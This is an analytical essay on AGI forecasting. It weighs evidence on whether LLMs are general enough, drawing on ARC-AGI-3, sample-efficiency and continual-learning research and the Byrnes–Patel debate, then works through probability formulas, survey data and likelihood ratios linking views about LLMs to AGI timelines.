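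These controls rule out remembered answers and, in the planning study, remembered wording, but the models could still have practiced on the same type of problem. ARC-AGI-1 kept its official test tasks secret, but this didn't prevent such practice because the public tasks were so similar. Its designers now say hidden tasks must differ in kind from anything they publish. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to meet that standard, but 25 of its games are public, and companies had six months to build similar ones before Astra's result. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did so, and Astra's success across the hidden games would be impressive even if it had.

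People also practise, and a mathematician's skill is no less real for having come from solving thousands of problems. People and models differ in how much practice they need and how far the benefits extend. ARC Prize argues that a reasoning model's ability is tied to the subjects it was trained on, while human reasoning is not. This overstates the contrast, since people also reason better about subjects they know. But if ARC Prize is even partly right, a company could make a model look general by training it on every kind of problem people think to test, and the model would still struggle with work that offers only a few examples to learn from.

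## Evidence on learning from few examples and learning on the job

An employer can't describe most jobs completely in advance. A new employee gets some instructions and corrections, remembers them, and is usually much better at the job after six months. A model could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to improve in this way, because each game is short and the model doesn't have to retain what it learns. Sceptics therefore now base much of their case on sample efficiency and continual learning. If LLMs are bad at both, forecasters need to know whether developers can add these abilities to LLMs or need a different kind of algorithm.

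### Imitation and reinforcement

Byrnes thinks LLMs use the wrong kind of learning algorithm. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argues that LLMs got most of their abilities by imitating human text, so they should be best where people have already supplied the concepts. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which used reinforcement learning (RL) to build all its knowledge of chess and Go from nothing, and within days surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. LLMs are also trained with RL, but he thinks it only slightly changes what they learned by imitation.

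One of Byrnes's arguments is that RL gives a model much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every fragment of text, but in RL it may get a single score for a very long attempt. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He first presented this as a claim about how much RL contributes to the model's capabilities, but he limited it to information after a reader asked why companies would then spend perhaps 20 percent of their compute on RL. The new claim is much weaker, because a small change could matter a great deal if it improves how the model reasons. Another reader pointed out that it takes information to store even which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a complete RL training program can fit in 500 lines of code.

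Byrnes also cites a 2025 experiment by Yue and colleagues, who found that a model without RL could usually solve the same problems as its RL-trained version if given up to about a thousand attempts. To illustrate what this would mean, he invents an example in which random text has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a task, imitation raises the chance to 0.1 percent, and RL raises it to 90 percent. In this example, imitation doubles the chance about 322 times and RL only about 10 times.

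Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite, that longer RL training let models solve problems the original model never solved. Byrnes doubts that these solutions were really new. If a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it will essentially never solve the problem. If RL raises the rate to 95 percent per step, the model will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts, even though it could already get each step right some of the time before RL.

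Byrnes may be right not to call this a new kind of solution, but a forecaster cares more about what the model can do than about which stage of training produced the ability. Most mathematical discoveries also consist largely of familiar steps. By combining such steps, RL could take LLMs well past existing knowledge, unless a problem needs a step that the original model would never try. All of these experiments used older, openly available models, and Byrnes warns against relying too much on the results.

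Byrnes's other evidence is that most LLM reasoning is still readable. RL usually rewards only the final answer, so a model that RL had completely transformed might write notes nobody could read. One reader objected that experts also express new insights in ordinary words, so readable notes don't show that the thinking behind them is unchanged. Byrnes accepts this and claims only that RL has not yet completely transformed the models. In his reply, he describes a teenager in her first number theory class who couldn't understand the notes she will write after years of advanced study.

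RL on LLMs differs less from AlphaZero's training than it seems to. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel describes RL on LLMs as a way of making data: the model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict them. *RL in Name Only?* similarly argues that the usual way of setting up the problem leaves little need for RL methods. But AlphaZero also learned by predicting the moves its own search had found, so learning to imitate the best of one's own output evidently doesn't by itself limit how good a system can become.

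AlphaZero had unlimited practice at board games, with exact results and an opponent that improved as fast as it did. Mathematics and programming come fairly close to these conditions, but running a company does not. Byrnes expects LLMs to do best where they have both human text to imitate and results that a program can check. He considers it an open question whether automatic checking alone could take an LLM far beyond anything people have thought about. If it could, the limit he proposes for LLMs would apply only to work that is hard to grade.

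### A child's words and a model's tokens

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Companies trained several recent open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The post describes the gap as about four orders of magnitude, but these figures imply more than five. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, and that the leading models train on up to a million times as many.

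The post's author thinks most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. Someone who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent at least 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while many AI systems start from random weights. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version, which they explored almost at random.

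This shows that people learn quickly partly because of what they already know, but it doesn't show how they came to know it. Evolution can't have supplied much of that knowledge directly because, as Patel points out, the human genome holds at most a few gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a large model. The genome could still contain a good learning method and good drives, such as curiosity.

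Children see and touch things as well as hearing words. According to the post, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. At the post's rate of about 4 bits per token, that is 600 trillion tokens from vision alone. Patel puts a person's whole sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred because there is no agreed way to count repetition, as when a child looks at the same wall all afternoon.

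Patel and Byrnes both answer that the total amount of sensory data hardly matters. Vision accounts for nearly all of it, yet people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. This seems to refute the idea that people need petabytes of video to become intelligent. It doesn't show that text alone would be enough for a child, since blind children still move around, touch things and get answers when they speak.

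### How much a bigger model would help

Larger models learn more from the same data. The post's author compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion weights in Claude Mythos. If each synapse counts as one weight, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is about 15 times larger. The author thinks this difference helps explain why people need so little data.

A standard equation for LLM training makes it possible to check how much:

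L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Increasing N shrinks only the middle term. In the original estimates, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. With these values, when a company divides its compute optimally between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data, because 1.82 to the power 1/0.28 is roughly 8.5. Patel gives the limit as about 10. A model only 15 times larger would need about four times less data.

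The limit is higher for models that start out smaller than optimal, which companies often choose because they are cheaper to run. If a model starts with ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to weights, making it infinitely large could cut the data it needs by a factor of about 30, which is still far less than the gap of 100,000 or more. Size therefore explains little of the gap if the equation also describes brains.

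The raw ratio of the words a model learns from to the words a person learns from may be a poor measure of how efficiently each learns, because part of the model's extra text gives it knowledge that no single person has. According to the post, even language models from 2022 predicted text better than people do. No one reaches an LLM's prediction error after 200 million words, or learns dozens of programming languages and most of medicine.

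Patel avoids that problem by comparing how people and models learn one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. According to Patel, companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, even for tasks like tidying Word documents, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. The companies might be buying more expert data than they need, since it costs little compared with what a better model earns, but they would hardly be spending billions of dollars a year on it if a few examples were enough.

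### Practice in imagination

The post's author thinks LLMs mainly lack a world model they can practise in. A person can practise for a conversation by imagining several ways it might go. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, similarly learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On 9 of the other 11, people beat every deep learning program in the comparison. In Private Eye, which rewards long exploration, people scored around 70,000 points and the program scored 100.

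*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) also reported better-than-human overall scores on this benchmark, without using a separate world model. Its method learns the value of each action, and it reached those scores mainly through larger networks and better training choices. Both programs show that deep learning systems can learn from little data in small, closed worlds, but neither had to learn anything like a profession.

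Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version played only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still want to know about the simulated games. Mental practice also takes up part of a human lifetime, because a person imagining a chess game is not paying attention to anything else. In reply to a reader, he rejected the idea that people unconsciously simulate events far faster than real time.

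Byrnes and the post's author discussed driving as a test. Byrnes says no known general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he thinks, someone would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data. The author replied that such a model might be too large to run in a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights. The author gave a 60 percent chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is less total experience than a teenager has had, so success would strongly support the post, but nobody has tried it.

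The author also conceded that LLMs still need "a few algorithmic ideas", especially for building a world model that is useful in new situations. The post's argument is stronger against the headline ratio than against Byrnes's claim that something is missing. The author expects developers to add the missing parts to deep learning in ways that require more computation, while Byrnes expects an algorithm that needs much less data and computation. Present evidence fits the author's view slightly better, since most known improvements in sample efficiency do require extra computation, but that evidence can't include an algorithm nobody has discovered.

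### Better algorithms or better data

If LLM training becomes several times more efficient every year, the gap might close without a new method. Byrnes disputes that rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the transformer and one correction to how companies balanced model size against data, he thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Common estimates for all algorithmic progress are around a three- to fourfold efficiency gain each year. He attributes much of the difference to better data and to ways of running the same calculations faster on particular chips. He also argues that one influential estimate counts the transformer's invention repeatedly, because its advantage over older networks increases with scale.

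One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that hardware prices might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these guesses to see whether his account was plausible, and he admits he has no experience training LLMs.

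Patel agrees that data is the main driver, citing the fact that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a model's answers without seeing the algorithm that produced them. But published research and staff who change employers could also explain the short delay. If Byrnes and Patel are right, the rapid efficiency gains in timeline models are weak evidence on whether LLMs are becoming better learners. Someone who expects ordinary progress to improve sample efficiency would then need a reason to expect faster improvement than before.

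### Learning in context and learning in weights

LLMs already learn quickly within their context window, the stretch of text they can take into account at once. They can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a single example. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), probably by the same writer as the June post, describes a window of 128,000 tokens, which holds about as much text as a 300-page book. This learning doesn't change the model's weights, so when the conversation ends, whatever the model worked out is lost unless something saves the text.

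When Patel writes essays with an LLM, its first few paragraphs are bad, he rewrites them, and by the fifth it has picked up his style. In the next session it has to start again. Zvi calls this a "Skill Issue" in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* because Patel could put much more work into his tools and what he gives the model to read.

Software can do a good deal of this automatically. Many products now store notes about the user, retrieve relevant documents, and summarise a long session when the context window fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such methods will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027 as models get better at writing and using notes. Not all models use notes well yet. In one informal test, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

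Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the case for better context. It did much better when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, even though its weights never changed. But each game is brief, while a person's experience of a job won't fit into a 300-page summary, and much of it is hard to write down. Reading a tennis coach's notes doesn't teach someone to hit the coach's backhand, and judgment about which experiment to run next may be just as hard to learn from notes. If written notes are enough for most jobs, continual learning is largely a software problem; otherwise, it requires some way to change the model's weights.

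### Success over time

A related argument is that a model's chance of success levels off as it spends more time on a problem, while a person's keeps rising because people learn from each failure. A model may repeat its mistakes, lose track of what it has tried, or be unable to form the concept it needs.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. A model with a constant 2 percent chance of solving a problem in each hour will solve it within 40 hours about 55 percent of the time. If learning doubles that hourly chance every ten hours, the chance of solving it within 40 hours rises to about 96 percent. If the solution requires an idea that the model can't reach from its present knowledge, extra hours won't help.

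METR measured something close to this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. Given two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. Given eight hours, the humans narrowly beat the agents, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, so only the improvement up to eight hours can show people learning within a task. The result is good evidence that humans gained more from extra time than agents did in 2024, but weak evidence that this is still true, because today's models would do far better.

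In more recent tests, which used simulated rooms with altered physics, GPT-6 Astra usually stopped long before it ran out of turns, so the results don't show whether its learning had levelled off or would have continued. Developers could probably train a model to be more persistent, but a model that kept going and learned nothing would be harder to fix. METR's time horizons don't distinguish between stopping early and failing to learn, because longer tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how much a worker must learn.

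### Models that update while in use

Several research groups are trying to let a model's weights change as it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design with a small memory network inside a language model. When the model reads something surprising, the memory network adjusts its weights to store it. The largest version had 760 million weights, tiny by current standards. After extra training, a Titans model answered over 90 percent of questions correctly when the necessary facts were scattered through a million tokens of text.

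The same researchers then designed Hope, a model in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new information can gradually become more permanent. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its ability in the first language when it learned the second. A version of Hope with three speeds of updating kept nearly all of its ability in the first language.

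NVIDIA has published an account of TTT-E2E, another method that updates weights while the model is in use. Its developers found no point at which it stopped improving with scale and suggested that a basic solution to long context might arrive in 2026. They were describing their own work, and using a long text is easier than learning a profession.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that people are still better than models at continual learning. The tests of Titans and Hope mostly measure memory, but an employee also has to notice which experiences matter, draw the right lesson from a single mistake and apply it to a case that looks different. The translation experiment comes closest to testing these skills, but it covers only two languages and one kind of task.

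For some of the Hope experiments, the researchers took an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model, replaced some of its fixed parts with ones that update, and trained it further. If this works at full scale, companies will be able to add continual learning to LLMs instead of starting again with a different kind of system. No leading model learned this way when *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared.

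Cost is another obstacle. Companies run LLMs cheaply by using one set of weights to serve many users at once, and they would lose much of that saving if every user's copy were different. A large business might still pay for a model that learns from its code and internal documents. Updates could also create new risks, since they might change a model's behavior after it has passed its safety tests.

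People in the industry disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and didn't expect a solution in the next few years. Sutskever largely agreed, but Amodei was more hopeful.

### Training for every job in advance

Patel thinks the companies' behaviour supports him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that they wouldn't need to build so many job skills into their models if they expected the models to learn well at work. One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he argues that most jobs also require many skills specific to one company, which AI has no reliable way to pick up.

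The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected continual learning in two years would still want to sell a more useful model now. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he describes another possible motive, which is the hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach models to solve problems in general and to make progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. If that works, poor sample efficiency may stop mattering.

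Patel also grants that a company can make money from a very inefficient learner, because it pays for the training once and uses the result in billions of sessions. Suppose it costs $10 million to prepare a model for a task, and the model saves employers $50,000 a year per worker. The training pays for itself in about a week if 10,000 people do that task, but takes 40 years if only five do, and the task will probably have changed by then. Inefficient learners could therefore automate a lot of common work and leave many small or changing jobs to people. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

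According to Patel, the companies plan to deal with the remaining jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. But research is a job in which people learn for months from a small number of results. An AI researcher that learned slowly would have to run very many experiments to compensate, which is easier when each one uses few resources and a program can score it. But testing whether a model has become good at learning an unfamiliar job may take weeks of work in that job.

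## How much a short forecast depends on generality, in numbers

Someone who expects AGI within ten years and then learns that LLMs will never reach AGI should consider it less likely in that time. How much less likely depends on the chance they gave other methods, which we can't infer from their forecast date alone.

Let G be the claim that LLMs scale to AGI, and let T be the claim that AGI of some kind arrives within ten years. If P(T|G) is the probability of T when G is true, then

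P(T) = P(G) × P(T|G) + P(not G) × P(T|not G).

The first product covers the possibility that LLMs are enough, and the second covers the possibility that they aren't. On learning that G is false, the forecaster moves from P(T) to P(T|not G). The forecast's dependence on G is the size of that fall:

dependence = P(G) × [P(T|G) − P(T|not G)].

A forecast therefore depends heavily on G only if the forecaster gives G a good chance and also expects much less from other methods.

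### Two forecasters who agree about LLMs

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 60 percent chance that LLMs scale to AGI, and a 60 percent chance of AGI within ten years if they do. If LLMs don't scale, Ana puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 percent, and Ben puts it at 5 percent.

Ana: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44

Ben: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

Ana's and Ben's forecasts are only six points apart. But if they learn that LLMs can't become AGI, Ana's falls from 44 to 20 percent and Ben's from 38 to 5 percent. Ana's drops by a little over half, which still leaves her with short timelines, while Ben's drops by nearly nine-tenths. They have the same opinion of LLMs, so that opinion can't explain the difference.

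The opposite news would raise both forecasts to 60 percent. A sceptic on the forum LessWrong changed their view in a similar way after losing a bet about LLM progress, when Claude Opus 4.6 got a surprisingly high score. The sceptic had become more convinced that companies could reliably turn money into new abilities by training transformers, and now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. Yet the sceptic had recently written that LLMs had still produced no very convincing original insights.

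At the other extreme, Byrnes is already confident that G is false, so proof of that would hardly change his range of 5 to 25 years.

For AGI to have less than a 0.1 percent chance by 2032, as the Effective Altruism Forum post claimed, both products in the formula must be below 0.1 percent, and doubts about LLMs reduce only the first. The critic who objected to this figure would have accepted "less than 20 percent" for a new method. The author replied that the answer depends on whether someone has already thought of the right method, and how long ago, which seemed "basically unknowable". That uncertainty is a reason for a moderate probability. If there is a 5 percent chance that the right method is already well into development, and such a method has a 10 percent chance of becoming AGI by 2032, that alone contributes 0.5 percent, five times the author's limit.

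### Why the window matters

A new method takes time to find and develop, so the possibility of finding one adds little to the chance of AGI in the next few years. Suppose that if LLMs are enough, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If they aren't enough, someone must first find another method, which then takes two years to develop. The chance of finding it is also the same each year until someone does. The table uses yearly chances that match Ana's ten-year figures.

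| Window | Chance of AGI if LLMs are enough | Chance if they aren't | Ana's forecast | Share lost if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 24% | 3% | 16% | 82% |
| 5 years | 37% | 8% | 25% | 68% |
| 10 years | 60% | 20% | 44% | 55% |
| 20 years | 84% | 39% | 66% | 40% |

Ana's three-year forecast falls by fewer percentage points than her ten-year forecast (13 against 24) because it was low to begin with, but it falls by a much larger share. On the same assumptions, Ben's three-year forecast falls from 15 percent to less than 1 percent. Ana and Ben would therefore give almost the same forecast for the next three years, and both forecasts would depend mostly on LLMs.

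The first row depends heavily on the two years of development. Without them, Ana would lose 62 percent of her three-year forecast instead of 82 percent. If development took three years or more, she would lose all of it. A confident forecast of AGI in two or three years, like Hassabis's, must therefore be mainly a forecast about existing methods.

### Greenblatt's 65 percent

In the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is maybe a 65 percent chance that LLMs will have been the key method. He hadn't thought about the number very carefully, but found it hard to imagine raising it above 90 percent or lowering it below 30.

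Greenblatt's 0.65 is an estimate of P(G|T), the probability that LLMs are enough given that AGI comes early, not the P(G) in the formula. The two can differ a lot. Ana gives G a 60 percent chance, but 36 of the 44 percentage points in her ten-year forecast come from cases where LLMs are enough, so her P(G|T) is 82 percent. Early AGI would be evidence for G because she thinks AGI is more likely to come early if LLMs are enough.

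P(G|T) does give the share of a forecast that would be lost on learning that G is false, but only in combination with P(G):

share lost = [P(G|T) − P(G)] / [1 − P(G)].

Greenblatt would lose 42 percent of his forecast if his P(G) were 40 percent, and 30 percent if it were 50 percent. At 65 percent he would lose nothing, since early AGI would then be just as likely with or without LLMs. His figure also doesn't determine P(T), since someone could think AGI before 2035 very unlikely and still expect LLMs to be the main cause if it happened.

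In an earlier comment, Greenblatt described a common view, pretty similar to his own, with a median date for AGI around 2035 to 2050 and a chance of perhaps 25 percent in the next six years or so. He pointed out that someone with this view can also think LLM progress will probably stall. For example, if P(G) is 40 percent, P(T|G) is 50 percent and P(T|not G) is about 8 percent, with T now meaning AGI within six years, the total is about 25 percent. It would fall to about 8 percent if LLMs turned out not to be enough. These inputs are invented, and many others would fit his description equally well.

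### What counts as LLMs succeeding

Besides LLMs becoming AGI, Greenblatt's 65 percent includes LLMs that fully automate AI research and models that start as LLMs and then learn long tasks by reinforcement learning. He gave only about 30 percent to the claim that superintelligence would come basically from scaling LLMs, and was even less sure of that number. Much of the difference presumably comes from cases in which LLMs do the research that produces a different kind of system.

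This matters for the argument that limited models could automate AI research. If they did and the research produced a new method, G as defined above would be false, but Greenblatt would still credit LLMs. His G would be false only if LLMs could neither become AGI nor automate the research needed to reach it. That would weaken a short forecast more than learning only that LLMs can't become AGI themselves.

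Developers might also combine a new method with LLMs, and such hybrids cause a similar problem. Byrnes doubts that combining them would help much, since he thinks LLM researchers already know about the brain's useful tricks outside the cortex. Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 20 percent from LLMs alone, 10 percent from a hybrid and 5 percent from something unrelated, for a total of 35 percent. P(G|T) is then 86 percent if hybrids count as LLMs and 57 percent if they don't. Two people could therefore give very different answers to Greenblatt's question while agreeing about what will happen.

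"Not G" also includes methods that aren't brain-like. Even if AGI came from something very different from LLMs, Greenblatt wouldn't give most of the probability to the kind of system Byrnes describes. So someone can reject Byrnes's account of the brain and still put P(T|not G) above zero.

### The 20 percent that would remain

The commenter who argued from cheap computing power estimated P(T|not G) directly, at about 20 percent for the next decade if progress fizzles, and put a limit of about 25 percent on the probability that arguments not involving LLMs could support.

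The 25 percent figure is an upper limit for someone who ignores LLMs, while the 20 percent figure is for someone who has seen them fail. We should expect the second figure to be lower, because a failure of LLMs is some evidence that AGI is hard. But both figures are rough, and the first is only an upper limit, so the five-point gap doesn't measure how much a failure should lower the estimate.

Forecasters who accept both Greenblatt's 65 percent and the commenter's 20 percent could still make very different forecasts, depending on their P(G). Each row below is consistent with both figures.

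| P(G) | P(T given G) | Forecast P(T) | Fall if G is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 40% | 20 points |
| 40% | 56% | 34% | 14 points |
| 50% | 37% | 29% | 9 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 3 points |

Oddly, the forecast goes down as confidence in LLMs goes up, because other methods must supply 35 percent of the total. Greater confidence in LLMs means fewer cases in which they fail. Other methods succeed in 20 percent of those cases, so they contribute less, and the total must shrink to keep their share at 35 percent. A person with high confidence in LLMs and a high overall forecast would have to give up one of the two borrowed figures, the 35 percent or the 20 percent.

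The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton has made a guess of similar size. According to the sceptical forum post, he gave a 25 percent chance of "understanding the mind" within eight years of publishing his research plan. But it isn't clear that someone who understood the mind could immediately build one, so this is not quite an estimate of P(T|not G).

### A stall as evidence

The formula assumes that forecasters learn only that G is false. In practice, they would learn this by seeing LLMs stop improving, which would also be evidence about how hard AGI is to build.

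Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be hard or fairly easy to build. LLMs have a 90 percent chance of being enough if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. That averages to 60 percent, the same as for Ana and Ben. If LLMs aren't enough, another method has a 50 percent chance of producing AGI within ten years in the easy case and a 10 percent chance in the hard case.

The average of 50 and 10 is 30 percent, and it's tempting to use that as P(T|not G). But LLMs would seldom fail if AGI were easy, so after a failure the chance that it is easy drops from 50 percent to

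0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

The right value of P(T|not G) is then 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.1, or 15 percent, half the first answer. The sceptic who debated the commenter worried about this kind of mistake. The sceptic thought many people would still expect AGI in about a decade even if the present wave of progress fizzled out, because they would repeat an old belief without recalculating it.

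The size of the correction depends on why LLMs stall, and the commenter said that the 20 percent depended on "the nature of the fizzle". If companies run out of money or text while larger models are still getting better, we learn something about budgets and data but not much about intelligence. If models stop improving despite ample computation and data, they are much more likely to be missing something important. LLMs could also stall after becoming excellent programmers. Researchers would then have better tools for the search than they have today.

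A stall would also take time to recognise. One writer replying to Greenblatt suggested replacing his 2035 with 2030 or 2032. By then, companies would need new chip factories to keep increasing computation at the present rate, and easily available training text would have run out. If LLMs still hadn't come close to fully automating AI research, the writer would take it as a "huge update" towards thinking a new method is needed.

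On that timetable, a forecaster might not conclude that G is false until halfway through the decade. Ana gives other methods a 20 percent chance over the ten years from 2026. If she reaches 2031 with no new method in sight, only five of those years are left, and by her assumptions the chance has fallen to 8 percent. Her forecast would have fallen much further than the formula implies, simply because time had passed.

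### Money and researchers after a stall

P(T|not G) also depends on whether a stall leads to more work on other methods, as Alexander expects, or drives investors away. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, thinks that once scaling stalls, a full search will find a better method if one exists.

Suppose Ana's 20 percent assumes steady work on alternatives, and the yearly chance of finding a method is proportional to that work. Doubling the work for the whole period would raise her figure to about 36 percent, and halving it would lower it to about 11 percent. If she thought doubling and halving were equally likely, her average would be about 23 percent, close to her original figure, but she would be much less certain about what would follow a stall.

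The two effects could come one after the other. After a stall, laboratories would still own their computers and could use them to test other ideas for a while, even if nobody would lend them money to buy more computers. A short burst of experiments followed by a long decline would favour methods researchers already have in mind and do little for any that first need years of theory.

### What surveys ask

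A survey could supply the values for the formula if the same people answered questions about both method and date. The two surveys that people are most likely to cite each cover only one of these topics.

A report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, draws on a panel of 24 researchers and a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 percent of the survey respondents came mainly from academia. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

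This is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among these researchers, but it doesn't mean they gave G a 24 percent chance. If everyone who said "unlikely" meant 30 percent and everyone else meant 70, the average would be about 40 percent. If the first group meant 5 percent instead, it would be about 21. The question also covered all current approaches, not only LLMs, and left people to decide how much improvement still counts as scaling. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on (only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body), so the people who answered about AGI may not be typical of the 475.

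The survey didn't ask these doubters when they expected AGI from other methods. Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen could both have ticked "very unlikely", although they disagree about how long a replacement will take.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert gives even odds that it happens by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. A person who held both of the expert medians would give AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

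Both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They rated the effect on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. This question is closer to one about transformative AI than one about AGI, but it also doesn't specify a method.

The experts disagree a great deal, which the median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the paper that introduced the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel may also be too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on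 three earlier benchmarks. That is a reason to expect higher test scores than the panel does, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner.

Wording could matter too, because a question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question put to the panel, and in the discussion someone defended questions about other people's views as a common way to get more honest answers. Such questions may make answers more honest, but an expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI would give a later date for their agreement than for AGI itself.

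Solving for P(T|not G) with P(G) from the AAAI survey and P(T) from the Institute's panel would be a mistake, because the two groups answered at different times, with different definitions, and may have had different opinions about LLMs. If the panelists were more optimistic about LLMs than AAAI's respondents, the calculation would assign to other methods some of the probability that the panelists meant for LLMs.

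One group of forecasters explained their estimates of how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Most of those with high estimates thought incremental improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human collaborators. Those with low estimates often argued that LLMs fundamentally can't do it. So opinions about LLMs seem to influence people's timelines, at least for mathematics. But some of the disagreement was only about what "substantially" means, and the explanations don't show what the optimists would expect if they changed their minds about LLMs.

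Even a survey that asked one group for P(G), P(T|G) and P(T|not G) would have to combine each person's answers before averaging across people. Suppose one expert gives LLMs a 90 percent chance of being enough and an 80 percent chance of AGI within ten years if they are, while another gives 10 and 20 percent. The case where LLMs are enough then contributes 72 percentage points to the first expert's forecast and 2 to the second's, an average of 37. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 50 percent times 50 percent, or 25 points, which is 12 too low.

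## Observations that would tell the positions apart

An observation separates two positions only if they give it different probabilities. Let A be the claim that LLMs are general enough to reach AGI, and B the claim that they aren't. When someone sees evidence E,

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(E|A) / P(E|B).

Statisticians call the fraction P(E|A)/P(E|B) the likelihood ratio. Suppose E is next year's models mastering a new benchmark, and P(E|A) is 90 percent. If B means that LLMs can't handle anything new, P(E|B) might be 20 percent. The ratio is then 4.5, and a success would move someone from even odds to 82 percent confidence in A. But many sceptics expect companies to train their models for any benchmark that attracts attention. On that version of B, P(E|B) might be 75 percent, which lowers the ratio to 1.2, and the same success would move the person only to 55 percent.

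Ruthenis is a sceptic of this kind. In March 2025, in *A Bear Case*, he mostly expected models to beat the FrontierMath problems by the end of that year, because "it's not that difficult". In September 2026, models mastered the hardest tier, which Epoch had added after he wrote. If that tier counts, he expected LLMs to succeed sooner than they did, so their success is hardly evidence against his scepticism.

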